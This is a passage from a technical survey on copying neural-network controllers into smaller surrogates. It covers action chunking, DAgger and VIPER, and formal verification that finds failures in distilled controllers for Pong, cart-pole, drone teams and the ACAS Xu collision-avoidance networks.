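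On an unstable plant, chunking makes compounding error worse. In the temperature example, a surrogate could have the original's rule, v = -0.7y, but an implicit model with a growth factor of 1.1 instead of the plant's 1.2. Acting one step at a time, it halves deviations at each step, like the original. A chunk of n steps multiplies them by 0.125 × 1.2^n + 0.875 × 0.4^n, which is 1.11 at n = 12, so chunks of 12 or more steps make the loop diverge. Zhang and colleagues found chunking disastrous on HalfCheetah, which they attribute to the plant's instability. It helped on a simulated task of hanging up a tool, where the policy only set target positions, so the plant it controlled was already stable.

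### The 2026 dispute over why chunking works

Robot learners usually copy people, who pause, hesitate and remember what they just did. Two studies from 2026 try to separate the effects of this behavior from compounding error.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) used a *delayed policy*, which picks a new action at every step based on an observation from several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so it shouldn't help if chunking works by reducing the number of decisions. They trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations from two simulated benchmarks, Libero and Robomimic. The table gives success rates in percent, with the best chunk length and the best delay for each benchmark.

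| Benchmark | One step at a time | Chunked | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90 a fixed delay beat chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this partly to the delayed controller's use of older observations, which have accumulated less of the surrogate's error and so lie closer to the training data. They prove that, on a deterministic plant that doesn't amplify differences in state or action, error under one-step control can grow like 2^T, while chunks and delays of k steps both limit the growth to (k+1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 10 that is still about 26 billion, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these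 methods works.

The delay also helped fit the demonstrations. On Libero-90, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the person's action better than the current one, for example when people paused at a drawer handle before pulling. But chunking didn't help most on the tasks where this was most common, so Lazzati and colleagues conclude that memory only partly explains why chunking helps.

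A fixed delay fell well short of chunking on Tool Hang. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of many ages, and Lazzati and colleagues argue that it therefore works like an *ensemble*, a group of models whose errors partly cancel. Choosing the delay at random at every step closed most of the gap. The pattern held on a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks and 50 test runs per policy. These results were at 15 to 20 actions per second, but delays no longer matched chunks at 50 to 60.

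Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, varied the demonstrator instead. Their diffusion policies received the last two observations, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them. With human demonstrations, success was highest in all four simulated tasks when the policy executed an intermediate number of actions. With scripted demonstrators that needed no more memory than the policy had, executing one action at a time was best or close to it. In a furniture assembly task, adding hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script made an intermediate number best again.

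They then tested compounding on the furniture task. If long chunks help mainly by limiting compounding, reducing it by other means should help short chunks most and move the best chunk length toward one action. They used HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which a person decides when the demonstrator takes over from the surrogate. For each of five chunk lengths, they started from 200 demonstrations and ran three rounds of 40 corrections. The best chunk length didn't noticeably change for the demonstrator with hidden memory, and it became only slightly shorter for the one without. Adding demonstrations had a similarly small effect, except that with only 100 demonstrations, even the demonstrator without hidden memory was best copied in chunks of four.

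Zeng and colleagues point out that their test has a weakness in the case with hidden memory. The corrections came from the same demonstrator and carried the same ambiguity, so they could repair missed insertions but not endless realigning. A longer observation history did help. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that used 12 to 20 observations and executed fewer than four actions succeeded in up to 93.2 percent of runs. The best policy with two observations executed six actions and succeeded in 90.6 percent.

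These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even with a deterministic demonstrator that used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the difference came from too little training data or from the demonstrator's success rate of only about 70 percent. Keeping only its successful runs may have made its behavior appear to depend on the past.

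The memory explanation doesn't apply when the controller being copied is a neural network that acts only on the current state, because that network has no hidden pauses to imitate. Compounding error is the remaining reason to use chunking, and the furniture results suggest that it matters most when recordings are scarce, which they seldom are when the original is a program in a simulator. This is a reason not to use chunking by default for distilled controllers, although the plants that Simchowitz and colleagues designed show that chunking can matter a great deal in a bad case.

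Chunking also makes the controller slower to react. Suppose the temperature plant is at rest when a chunk of ten zero actions begins, and a steady outside disturbance then adds 0.09 at each step. The original controller, which reads the state at every step, would hold the deviation below 0.18. Under the chunk, the deviation passes the safety limit at step 7, three steps before the controller reads the state again. On the stable plant y' = 0.9y + v, the same disturbance takes the deviation to 0.59 by the end of the chunk, which is within the limit but more than three times what the original would allow.

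## Correcting the surrogate on the states it visits

Random pushes widen the range of states in the recordings, but the engineer has to guess how far and in which direction the surrogate will stray. An engineer who can query the original controller can instead run the surrogate, collect the states it reaches and find out what the original would have done in each one. Ross and colleagues presented this training method, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), at a conference in April 2011.

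### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds:

1. Run the original, record its states and actions, and train a first surrogate on them.
2. Run the current surrogate and record every state it visits.
3. Look up the original's action in each of those states. The original doesn't have to control the plant for this.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new surrogate on the whole collection.
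5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the surrogate that did best in validation.

The temperature plant y' = 1.2y + v, with the original controller v = -0.7y, serves as an example. Suppose the tree-learning program may use at most two leaves, splits where the squared error is smallest, and gives each leaf the average of its recorded actions. Runs start at y = 0 and last up to 30 steps, stopping early if the deviation passes 1 in either direction.

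| Tree | Trained on | Output | Run from y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 recorded states, all at 0 | 0.001 everywhere | passes 1 at step 30 |
| 2 | the same, plus 30 states from tree 1's run | -0.457 above 0.359, otherwise -0.024 | passes -1 at step 13 |
| 3 | the same, plus 13 states from tree 2's run | -0.395 above 0.248, otherwise +0.032 | stays between -0.10 and 0.33 |

Tree 1 is surrogate B. Its run provides labels for deviations up to 0.98. Tree 2 puts the six largest deviations in one leaf and all other states, including the zeros, in a second leaf, where the average action is slightly negative. At y = 0 this action pushes the plant below zero, where tree 2 doesn't correct the deviation, so tree 2 fails sooner than tree 1. But its run provides labels for negative deviations, which make the second leaf's output positive in tree 3. Under tree 3 the deviation rises slowly, crosses 0.248,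 drops back and rises again. Tree 3's actions still differ from the original controller's by as much as 0.2, but the differences no longer accumulate.

The correction holds only for runs like the ones DAgger collected. Tree 3 never reaches y = -0.2 when it starts at 0. When it starts at -0.2 instead, the deviation passes -1 at step 17.

The full algorithm also has a mixing weight β between 0 and 1. During data collection in round i, the original controls each step with probability β_i and the surrogate with probability 1 - β_i, but the original always provides the labels. In the first round β is 1, so the original controls every step, as in ordinary recording. After that, β can drop straight to 0, as in the table, or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. Ross and colleagues recommend mixing because early surrogates make many mistakes and visit states that later ones won't reach.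 The average of β over all rounds has to go to 0, because otherwise the data would reflect the states the mixture visits instead of those the surrogate visits.

### The guarantee

The proof treats training as a repeated game from online learning. In each round, the learner makes a choice and then sees the loss for that choice. The learner's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if its regret goes to 0 as the number of rounds grows.

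In DAgger the choice in round i is surrogate i, and its score is its average loss on the states it visits, which nobody knows before the run. Retraining on all the data means picking the policy that would have done best over the rounds so far, a strategy known as *follow the leader*. Let ε_N be the lowest average loss that any single policy in the model class achieves over the states of all N rounds, and let γ_N be the regret. Leaving the mixing aside, the argument is short:

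1. Surrogate i's score in round i is its loss on its own states.
2. By the definition of regret, the N scores average at most ε_N + γ_N.
3. At least one score is no higher than the average, so at least one surrogate has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states.
4. If the loss is never smaller than the 0-1 error, the recoverability bound uTε applies to that surrogate and gives

J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + uT(ε_N + γ_N)

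To make the average regret vanish, Ross and colleagues assume that the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that as a function of the policy's parameters it curves upward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. One more round of data then moves the best policy by an amount that shrinks like 1/i in round i. So surrogate i does hardly worse on its own round than surrogate i+1, which has already been fitted to that round's data. These differences also shrink like 1/i, so over N rounds they add up to about ln N, and the average regret is of the order of ln N/N. A linear controller trained with squared error and a small penalty on large weights meets the condition.

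Mixing the two controllers adds a penalty to the bound on per-step error. If the original controls each step with probability β, the surrogate controls all T steps of a run with probability (1-β)^T, which is at least 1 - Tβ. The data are therefore close to the surrogate's own states only when β is well below 1/T. If β halves each round and T = 100, the proof assumes the largest possible penalty for the first seven rounds. With a loss of at most 1, the total penalty after N rounds is about 17/N.

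#### What the guarantee assumes

The regret term uTγ_N falls to a constant once the number of rounds is of order uT, up to logarithmic factors, so an engineer with T = 100 and u = 10 needs roughly a thousand rounds. That count assumes unlimited runs in each round. With m runs per round, random sampling adds at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) to the per-step error, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For T = 100 and 99 percent confidence, keeping this term's share of the cost below 1 takes about 92,000 runs in total if u = 1 and about 9 million if u = 10. Ross and colleagues think a finer analysis could reduce the number of runs to order T ln(T/δ).

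The theorem guarantees that some surrogate in the sequence is good, but it need not be the last one. In the table, tree 2 is worse than tree 1. The engineer therefore has to keep every surrogate and compare them in closed loop. Ross and colleagues note that picking one at random also works, but the guarantee then holds only on average.

The bound also depends on ε_N, the error of the best policy in the class on the pooled states. This error doesn't shrink with more rounds. If the best small tree disagrees with the network in 2 percent of the pooled states, then with u = 10 and T = 100 the bound allows an extra cost of 20, however long training continues. The pool includes states that only the early, bad surrogates visited, so a small tree may use up leaves on states that the final surrogate never visits. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), which proposes another way to learn tree controllers,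 points out that a tree extracted from a network performs poorly when it approximates the network poorly.

### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. The surrogate was a linear controller that read a shrunken camera image and updated the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 points.

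A controller trained only on the person's own laps didn't improve with more laps. The laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes all the policies trained so far at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the original was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the surrogate had to choose the buttons from what was visible on the screen. Each round added 5,000 data points. Controllers were scored by the average distance they covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The controller trained on the planner's recordings often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped from some distance away and its recordings never showed Mario standing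 right next to one. DAgger's controllers got into that position themselves, so their training data included the planner's button choices for it.

Halving the mixing weight β each round gave an average score of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when β dropped to 0 after the first round. Ross and colleagues suspect that without mixing, Mario got stuck in one place in the early rounds and produced many nearly identical data points. When β shrank by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower and the score was still rising after 20 rounds.

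In the handwriting task, the program read each word letter by letter and used its previous prediction as an input when predicting the next letter. It got 82 percent of characters right when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6 percent when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5 percent when trained with DAgger. The gain is small, probably because only one part of the input depends on earlier predictions.

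All three tests ran for 20 rounds, far fewer than the theorem requires for long runs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the good results. The results are also averages over laps, stages and words. Having no falls on one track after 15 rounds is strong evidence about that track.

### Why DAgger suits the copying of networks

Steps 2 and 3 are awkward when the original is a human, because the person has to say what they would have done while the surrogate drives. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that people can't drive well without feeling the effect of their own actions, so their labels get worse, and that constant labeling exhausts them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, add that the car seems to the person to respond late, and that driving is less safe when the expert isn't fully in control. The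 early rounds also run a bad controller on a real machine.

An engineer who copies a neural network has none of these difficulties. The network gives the same output whether or not it is in control, it doesn't tire, and each label takes one evaluation. If the plant is simulated, a crash does no damage and produces useful data. The planner copied in Super Mario Bros. had the same advantages.

However, DAgger treats the network's outputs as correct. If the network acts badly far from its usual path, like the one that steers a drifting car further out of its lane, the surrogate learns to do the same, and a low error on the states it visits does little to prevent failure.

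### Weighting states by the cost of an error

DAgger treats every disagreement alike, although a wrong action just before a collision does more harm than one on an empty road. A person can't easily quantify the difference, but many trained networks can provide a number for it. The *Q-function* of the original, Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and leaving the original in control afterward. Networks trained by Q-learning compute it directly. If V(s) is the expected total reward when the original also chooses the action in s, then V(s) - Q(s, a) is the expected reward lost by choosing a instead, and u is the largest such difference.

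Bastani and colleagues use this in Q-DAgger, the method on which VIPER builds. It rests on an exact identity:

J(surrogate) - J(original) = T × average of V(s) - Q(s, surrogate's action)

The average covers the surrogate's own states. This is the telescoping sum behind the uTε bound before anyone replaces each term by its maximum u. The quantity on the right is hard to minimize directly, so Q-DAgger uses a simpler upper limit. It charges each disagreement the cost of the worst action in that state, V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), and runs DAgger on this weighted loss. With ε_N now the weighted loss of the best policy in the class, the bound becomes

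J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + Tε_N + a term that grows at most logarithmically

The factor u no longer appears in the formula, but the weights inside ε_N can be as large as u. The weighted bound is much tighter when errors fall in states where they do little harm. Suppose that in a 100-step task a wrong action adds 100 to the total loss in the critical 1 percent of states and at most 1 in the others. If the best tree is wrong in 2 percent of the states, none of them critical, DAgger's bound is uTε = 100 × 100 × 0.02 = 200, while the weighted bound is at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. If the errors include every critical state, the weighted bound rises to about 101. Weighting doesn't reduce the number of rounds the theorem requires, because that number still grows with the square of the largest weight.

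#### When fewer errors mean a worse controller

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting a surrogate's errors can mislead. The controller starts at 0 in a row of positions from -32 to 32, with a horizon of 99 steps. A downward exit at position -31 gives a reward of 99, the right end at position 32 gives 98.5, and everywhere else gives 0. The original controller walks left for 31 steps and takes the exit.

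The class contains only two surrogates, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" copies the original until position -31, then walks past the exit and earns nothing. "Always right" takes the opposite action to the original at each of 32 positions and earns 98.5. A method that counts disagreements picks "always left", although its one wrong action lowers the reward by 99. The 32 wrong actions of "always right" lower it by only 0.5 in total, because the original can always turn around.

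The exact loss V(s) - Q(s, a) ranks the two policies correctly, but the simpler weight that Q-DAgger trains on does not. In this example, trying to go down where there is no exit ends the run with nothing, so the worst action loses about 99 at nearly every position along the row. These positions therefore get nearly the same weight, and the weighted count also favors "always left". The weighting helps when the worst action is much worse in some states than in others, as in Pong, where a wrong paddle movement matters little while the ball is far away.

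#### VIPER and its trees

VIPER adapts Q-DAgger to decision trees. In each round it runs the current tree, labels the visited states with the network's actions and adds them to the pool. It then samples a training set from the pool, choosing each pair with probability proportional to its weight, and fits a new tree with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm. At the end it returns the tree that does best in validation. For networks that output only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. The weight then reflects how much more probable the network's most likely action is than its least likely one. This indicates how much reward an error would lose only to the extent that the probabilities track future reward.

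Bastani and colleagues trained decision trees to copy a deep Q-network that had won every point in 50 test games of Atari Pong. The trees received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the image. The researchers trained trees of different depths with VIPER and with plain DAgger, and looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score on Pong's scale of -21 to 21. VIPER ran for 80 rounds, with 10 runs per round.

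| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree a tenth of the size is much easier to verify. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are smaller because their leaves go to critical states, but they didn't test this separately. One of the paper's reviewers asked how much the size depends on the loss. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but finds they still don't give the best performance for their size.

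How small the tree can be depends on the task. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a cart. On HalfCheetah, whose actions are continuous, Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

### Why the proof doesn't cover decision trees

The guarantees for DAgger and Q-DAgger require an online learning method whose average regret goes to zero. Strong convexity of the loss ensures this, but it doesn't apply to decision trees, which have no smooth parameters and whose loss jumps when a threshold passes a data point. Bastani and colleagues say that no online learning algorithm with the required guarantees exists for trees, and they call their use of CART a heuristic. CART also chooses one split at a time, so it may miss the best tree for the data.

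In a small example of what can go wrong, a robot starts at a door in the middle of a corridor and moves one position left or right at each step. The original controller always moves toward the door, and steps left when the robot is at the door. Each surrogate is a decision tree with a single leaf, so it must always choose left or always choose right.

"Always left" walks to the left wall and stays there. In a 100-step run it disagrees with the original at 99 steps, and nearly all the new labels are "right". Retraining gives "always right", which disagrees at all 100 steps and collects only "left" labels, so the next retraining gives "always left" again. Each surrogate is wrong on about half of the pooled data, so ε_N is about 0.5, yet each is wrong in at least 99 percent of the states it visits. The leader keeps changing, so the regret never falls and more rounds don't help. A tree with two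 leaves would solve this case by splitting at the door.

Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that such failures can affect any learner that must pick its surrogates from the model class, not just CART. For every horizon of at least three steps, they construct a plant, an original and a model class for which no such learner can make the regret vanish. Their remedy is to let the learner mix policies from the class at random. In the corridor, a surrogate that tosses a coin at every step is wrong half the time on its own states, which matches ε_N. But a randomized mixture of trees loses much of a single tree's advantage for verification, because the verification tool must allow for every action the mixture might take. Li and Zhang's efficient algorithms also assume a subroutine that always finds the best policy in the class, which CART doesn't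 provide.

An engineer doesn't need a guarantee that training will produce a good tree. The bound uTε holds for any surrogate, however it was trained, so the engineer only needs to measure the chosen tree's error on the states it visits. This requires fresh runs of the tree that weren't used to train or choose it. The network can label the states in these runs with very little computation. If the error is too high, this tree isn't good enough, but the test doesn't show whether more training rounds or more leaves would fix it.

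### Gated and recent variants

Several variants query the original only when it seems necessary. In SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho train a second network to predict, without querying the original, whether the surrogate's steering differs from the original's by more than a set threshold. If it predicts that it does, the original takes over, and only those states receive labels. In a simulated car race, SafeDAgger needed far fewer queries than DAgger and completed more laps without a crash. The original in that test was a rule-based program, although the method is meant for human drivers. In HG-DAgger, the human expert decides when to take over, which keeps the labels natural. Kelly and colleagues also use the data to set a limit on the surrogate's own uncertainty, above which they expect it to be unsafe. They report better driving than with DAgger or behavior cloning, both in simulation and on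 a real car. Reducing queries matters little when copying a network in a simulator. Letting the expert take over also changes the data, because the expert often does so before the surrogate reaches the states its errors would lead to.

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) adds random noise to the states in the expert's corrections and computes movements that lead from the shifted states back to the expert's path. The noise should be about as large as the surrogate's real errors. Earlier methods found its size by trial or by having the expert work under noise. Wang and Kantor estimate it by comparing the surrogate's planned movements with the recorded ones and by having the surrogate follow the recorded path in simulation.

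They tested this with a simulated three-joint arm that has to reach a goal between obstacles. Behavior cloning succeeded in 68.0 percent of the runs. HG-DAgger succeeded in 79.9 percent after one round and 87.3 after five, and with the calibrated noise it succeeded in 82.0 and 89.3. A fixed noise level chosen in hindsight did just as well, so the method's main benefit is avoiding the search for that level. The best fixed level fell over the rounds, as expected if better surrogates stray less. On a harder task, reaching an engine lever in a photorealistic simulation, HG-DAgger didn't improve on behavior cloning. Most failures were collisions within the first second, before much intervention data could accumulate. The calibrated noise raised success from 58.0 to 68.8 percent after one round, but only to 63.4 after two, with uncertainties of four to five points. A planning program served as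 the expert in all these tests, and none used a real robot.

DAgger has also been applied to language models that work as software agents. In this setting a state is everything the agent has read and done so far, and an action is one turn, such as running a command or editing a file. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate a coding model with 30 billion. A random draw decides which model acts in each turn, and the large model acts less often in later rounds. The large model labels every turn, including those in which the small one acts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Li, Qiang and colleagues could run 466 of them.

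| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Behavior cloning on the large model's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| Small model runs alone, large model corrects its word probabilities | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger's lead over the next best method amounts to about 18 tasks for the smaller model and 17 for the larger.

Li and colleagues also measured the gap between the 4-billion-parameter model's word probabilities and the large model's in states the small model reached on its own. Under behavior cloning, this gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

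The mixing weight mattered more here than in Super Mario Bros. An untrained small model acting alone soon gets lost, so even a perfect label teaches it only what to do in a hopeless situation. After about 3,000 training samples, the mixed runs had produced a model that solved 20 percent of a 100-task subset, compared with 13 percent when the small model collected its data alone.

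## What closed-loop verification found in copied controllers

A test run shows what a copied controller does from one starting state. A verification tool covers every starting state its model allows. It either proves that no run goes wrong or, failing that, may find one that does. Researchers have used such tools on decision trees copied from neural networks and on neural networks copied from a lookup table, and some of the failures they found were in controllers with perfect test scores.

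### A Pong tree that could lose

Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong moves from one state to the next, so they couldn't verify the tree that plays it. Instead, they built a simpler game in which a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom edge. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle. The state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position.

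"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" describes a network that played a toy version of Pong and averaged a reward of 250 over 50 runs, the maximum for a 250-step run. VIPER, the paper's variant of DAgger, copied the network into a 31-node decision tree that also played perfectly. But 50 perfect runs only show, with 95 percent confidence, that a controller loses from fewer than about 6 percent of random starts.

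The proof that the tree never loses, however long the game, uses induction. The ball's vertical speed is always at least 1 unit per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to fall from the top of the screen and come back. If every ball that starts in the upper half is back there within 40 steps, then no ball ever gets past the paddle, because the same argument applies after each return.

The 40 steps fit into one logical formula. The tree's action is constant within a leaf, and the ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so the state space divides into finitely many regions with a linear rule for the next state in each. For every step t and every region, the formula contains a condition of the form "if state t-1 is in this region, then state t follows from it by this linear rule". The claim to prove is

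(all these rules hold, and state 0 is in the upper half) implies (state 1, or state 2, ..., or state 40 is in the upper half)

Bastani and colleagues gave the negation of this claim to Z3, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of logical and linear conditions. If no such numbers exist, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many starts. If Z3 finds some, they give each step of a losing game.

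Z3 found that when the ball starts near one side of the screen, the tree can move the paddle back and forth, miss the ball and lose. The original network doesn't fail on this counterexample, so in this case copying introduced the failure. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't know whether the network has other counterexamples.

They examined the losing game by hand and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. Their first repair added a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that region. The second left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, a change to the plant that gives the imperfect tree more room for error. After each repair, they reran Z3, which proved in less than 5 seconds that the controller never loses.

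### Cart-pole: a perfect score without stability

Bastani and colleagues next studied a cart that has to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The controller can only push left or right. They trained a network to balance the pole while moving the cart to the right, and it averaged a perfect score of 200 over 100 runs. A decision tree with a single split did equally well.

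Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that, under the extracted tree, the pole stays within the allowed angle for every start in which all four state variables are between -0.05 and 0.05. The proof covers only the first ten steps, a fifth of a second in the standard cart-pole simulation, and it replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation that is good only while the pole is nearly upright. Bastani and colleagues suggest that an inductive argument like the one for Pong, together with upper and lower bounds on the true motion, might remove both limits.

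They then trained a network to balance the pole without moving to the right, and again copied it into a tree that scored 200. This time they wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle at rest after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable. The score only requires that the pole doesn't fall too far, and a controller that must always push one way or the other can't hold a balanced pole still. A more accurate copy would therefore have been unstable too.

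To fix this, they copied a different controller, an iterative linear quadratic regulator, which computes its corrections from a model of the plant and is guaranteed to be stable near the balance point. The new tree had three nodes, with a linear rule in each leaf instead of a fixed action, and could push with any force up to a limit. It also scored 200, and they proved it stable for all starts in which no state variable exceeds 0.03 in size. Like the earlier proof, this one approximates the motion, but much more closely.

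### Cart-pole trees over 200 steps

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, checked cart-pole trees from the same starting states as the ten-step proof, but over a much longer horizon. They used VIPER to copy a deep Q-network into 21 trees, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128. A run fails if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees.

The verifier pushes the box of starting states forward for up to 200 steps, splitting it along the tree's thresholds. It uses the nonlinear equations of motion and encloses each result in a slightly larger box, so a "safe" verdict is a proof but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. The enlargement is tiny at each step, but a box that barely overlaps a neighboring leaf produces an extra piece with a different action, and these pieces accumulate.

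None of the 21 trees passed closed-loop verification. To check for false alarms, König and colleagues sampled 100 million starting states and, for 20 of the trees, found actual runs that failed before step 200.

Many of these 21 trees were poor controllers that an ordinary test would have rejected. Only three averaged at least 490 of a possible 500 steps over 30 test runs. Of these, the tree of depth 10 failed from 12 of the 100 million starts, so a test with 1,000 random starts has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. The tree of depth 3 also had real failures. Only the tree of depth 9 had no failures in the sampling. With 95 percent confidence, its probability of failing from a random start is below about 3 in 100 million, but the tool could not prove that it never fails.

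All three trees pass when the check stops after ten steps, the horizon of the earlier proof. So do three high-scoring trees that König and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, without copying a network. None of the six was provably safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof reached only step 27.

Bastani and colleagues report that the Pong network doesn't lose from the start where its copy lost. König and colleagues report results for the trees but not for the Q-network from the same starts, so copying errors might explain the trees' failures from 12 starts, or the Q-network might fail from those starts too.

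### Automatic repair

The repairs to the Pong tree depended on a person reading the counterexample. König and colleagues instead use counterexamples as training data. Their program traces each failing box back several steps, to states from which the controller might still recover, and starts half of the new training runs there. It then verifies the retrained controller and repeats.

On cart-pole, training with counterexamples raised the number of steps that could be proved safe from an average of 64 to at least 93, compared with 85 after further training from ordinary starts. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423. On a second task, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs with counterexamples ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every allowed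 start, compared with 46 without them.

Kresse and colleagues object that retraining changes the controller everywhere and may introduce new failures. Their method, ReachECO, changes only the actions in selected regions, much like the extra node in the Pong tree. When verification reaches an unsafe state, the program searches for a different action that keeps the next step safe. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier. For example, a car may already have been going too fast to brake in time. The program then goes back one step and searches for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer. Different failures may require different actions in the same region, so the program must find a set of actions that repairs all of them before it verifies the controller again.

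Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in their model of the plant. The procedure can end without an answer. They repaired controllers in three simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control and docking.

Both groups repaired controllers that they had trained directly, so neither result shows how well these methods work on copies. However, the König procedure does not depend on how the tree was trained, and ReachECO needs a controller with finitely many box-shaped regions and one action in each, which an ordinary decision tree has. An engineer who repairs a distilled tree deliberately makes it disagree with the original network in some states, so agreement with the network no longer measures the tree's quality.

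### Collision probabilities for a drone team

Farooq and Iqbal calculated probabilities for their drone trees instead of looking for a single bad run. They set 18 requirements for a team of five drones that has to reach three targets on a grid within 200 steps, and used PRISM to check them. The team met 16, including the limit on collisions, which had a probability of 0.3 percent against an allowed 1 percent. It failed the other two because it reached all three targets in only 43.8 percent of cases, when 50 percent was required, and divided roles among the drones less often than required.

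A model of all five drones at once would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones in pairs and added up the collision probabilities of the ten pairs. If each pair's probability is right, the sum is at least as high as the team's true collision probability. But each drone also reacts to drones outside the pair, which they modeled as random movers with behavior estimated from 1,000 recorded runs. The 0.3 percent is therefore an estimate and not an upper limit. They expect that replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges would raise it to about 0.8 percent.

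The result is about the trees, but Farooq and Iqbal want to know whether the networks are safe. They prove that the networks' probability of an unsafe event is at most the trees' probability plus Tε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, Tε is 4.2, so the bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. They therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2 percent, close to the trees' 0.3 percent. The networks reached all three targets in 48.2 percent of episodes, noticeably more often than the trees.

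### A collision-avoidance table copied into networks

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing, depending on where another aircraft is. Its designers computed this advice in advance and stored it in a table, which a neural network copies.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a table that scores five possible advisories at 120 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds and other inputs. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older certified aircraft computers, which need it to be below about 120 megabytes. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table for more than 6 percent of the combinations. Neural networks reproduced the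 table more accurately in 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space.

Here the table is the original policy and the networks are the surrogate. Because the networks were trained on the table's entries instead of recorded flights, their average error does not measure how closely they match the table in the states an aircraft reaches under either controller.

The version most researchers study has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. Most of this research checks single outputs, such as whether a network outputs a turn advisory when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) argues that such checks are not enough, because correctness depends on how the policy and its surroundings interact over time.

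#### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop under assumptions that favor the system. The other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. A collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they are at the same height. Their method works as follows:

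1. Add a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them. The networks then have finitely many possible inputs, so the program can simply run them instead of analyzing their layers.
2. Divide all collision states into small sets.
3. For each set and each advisory, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
4. Run the networks on the grid cells that cover those earlier states, and keep only the cells where they would have given that advisory.
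5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no cells are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the distance at which the system becomes active.

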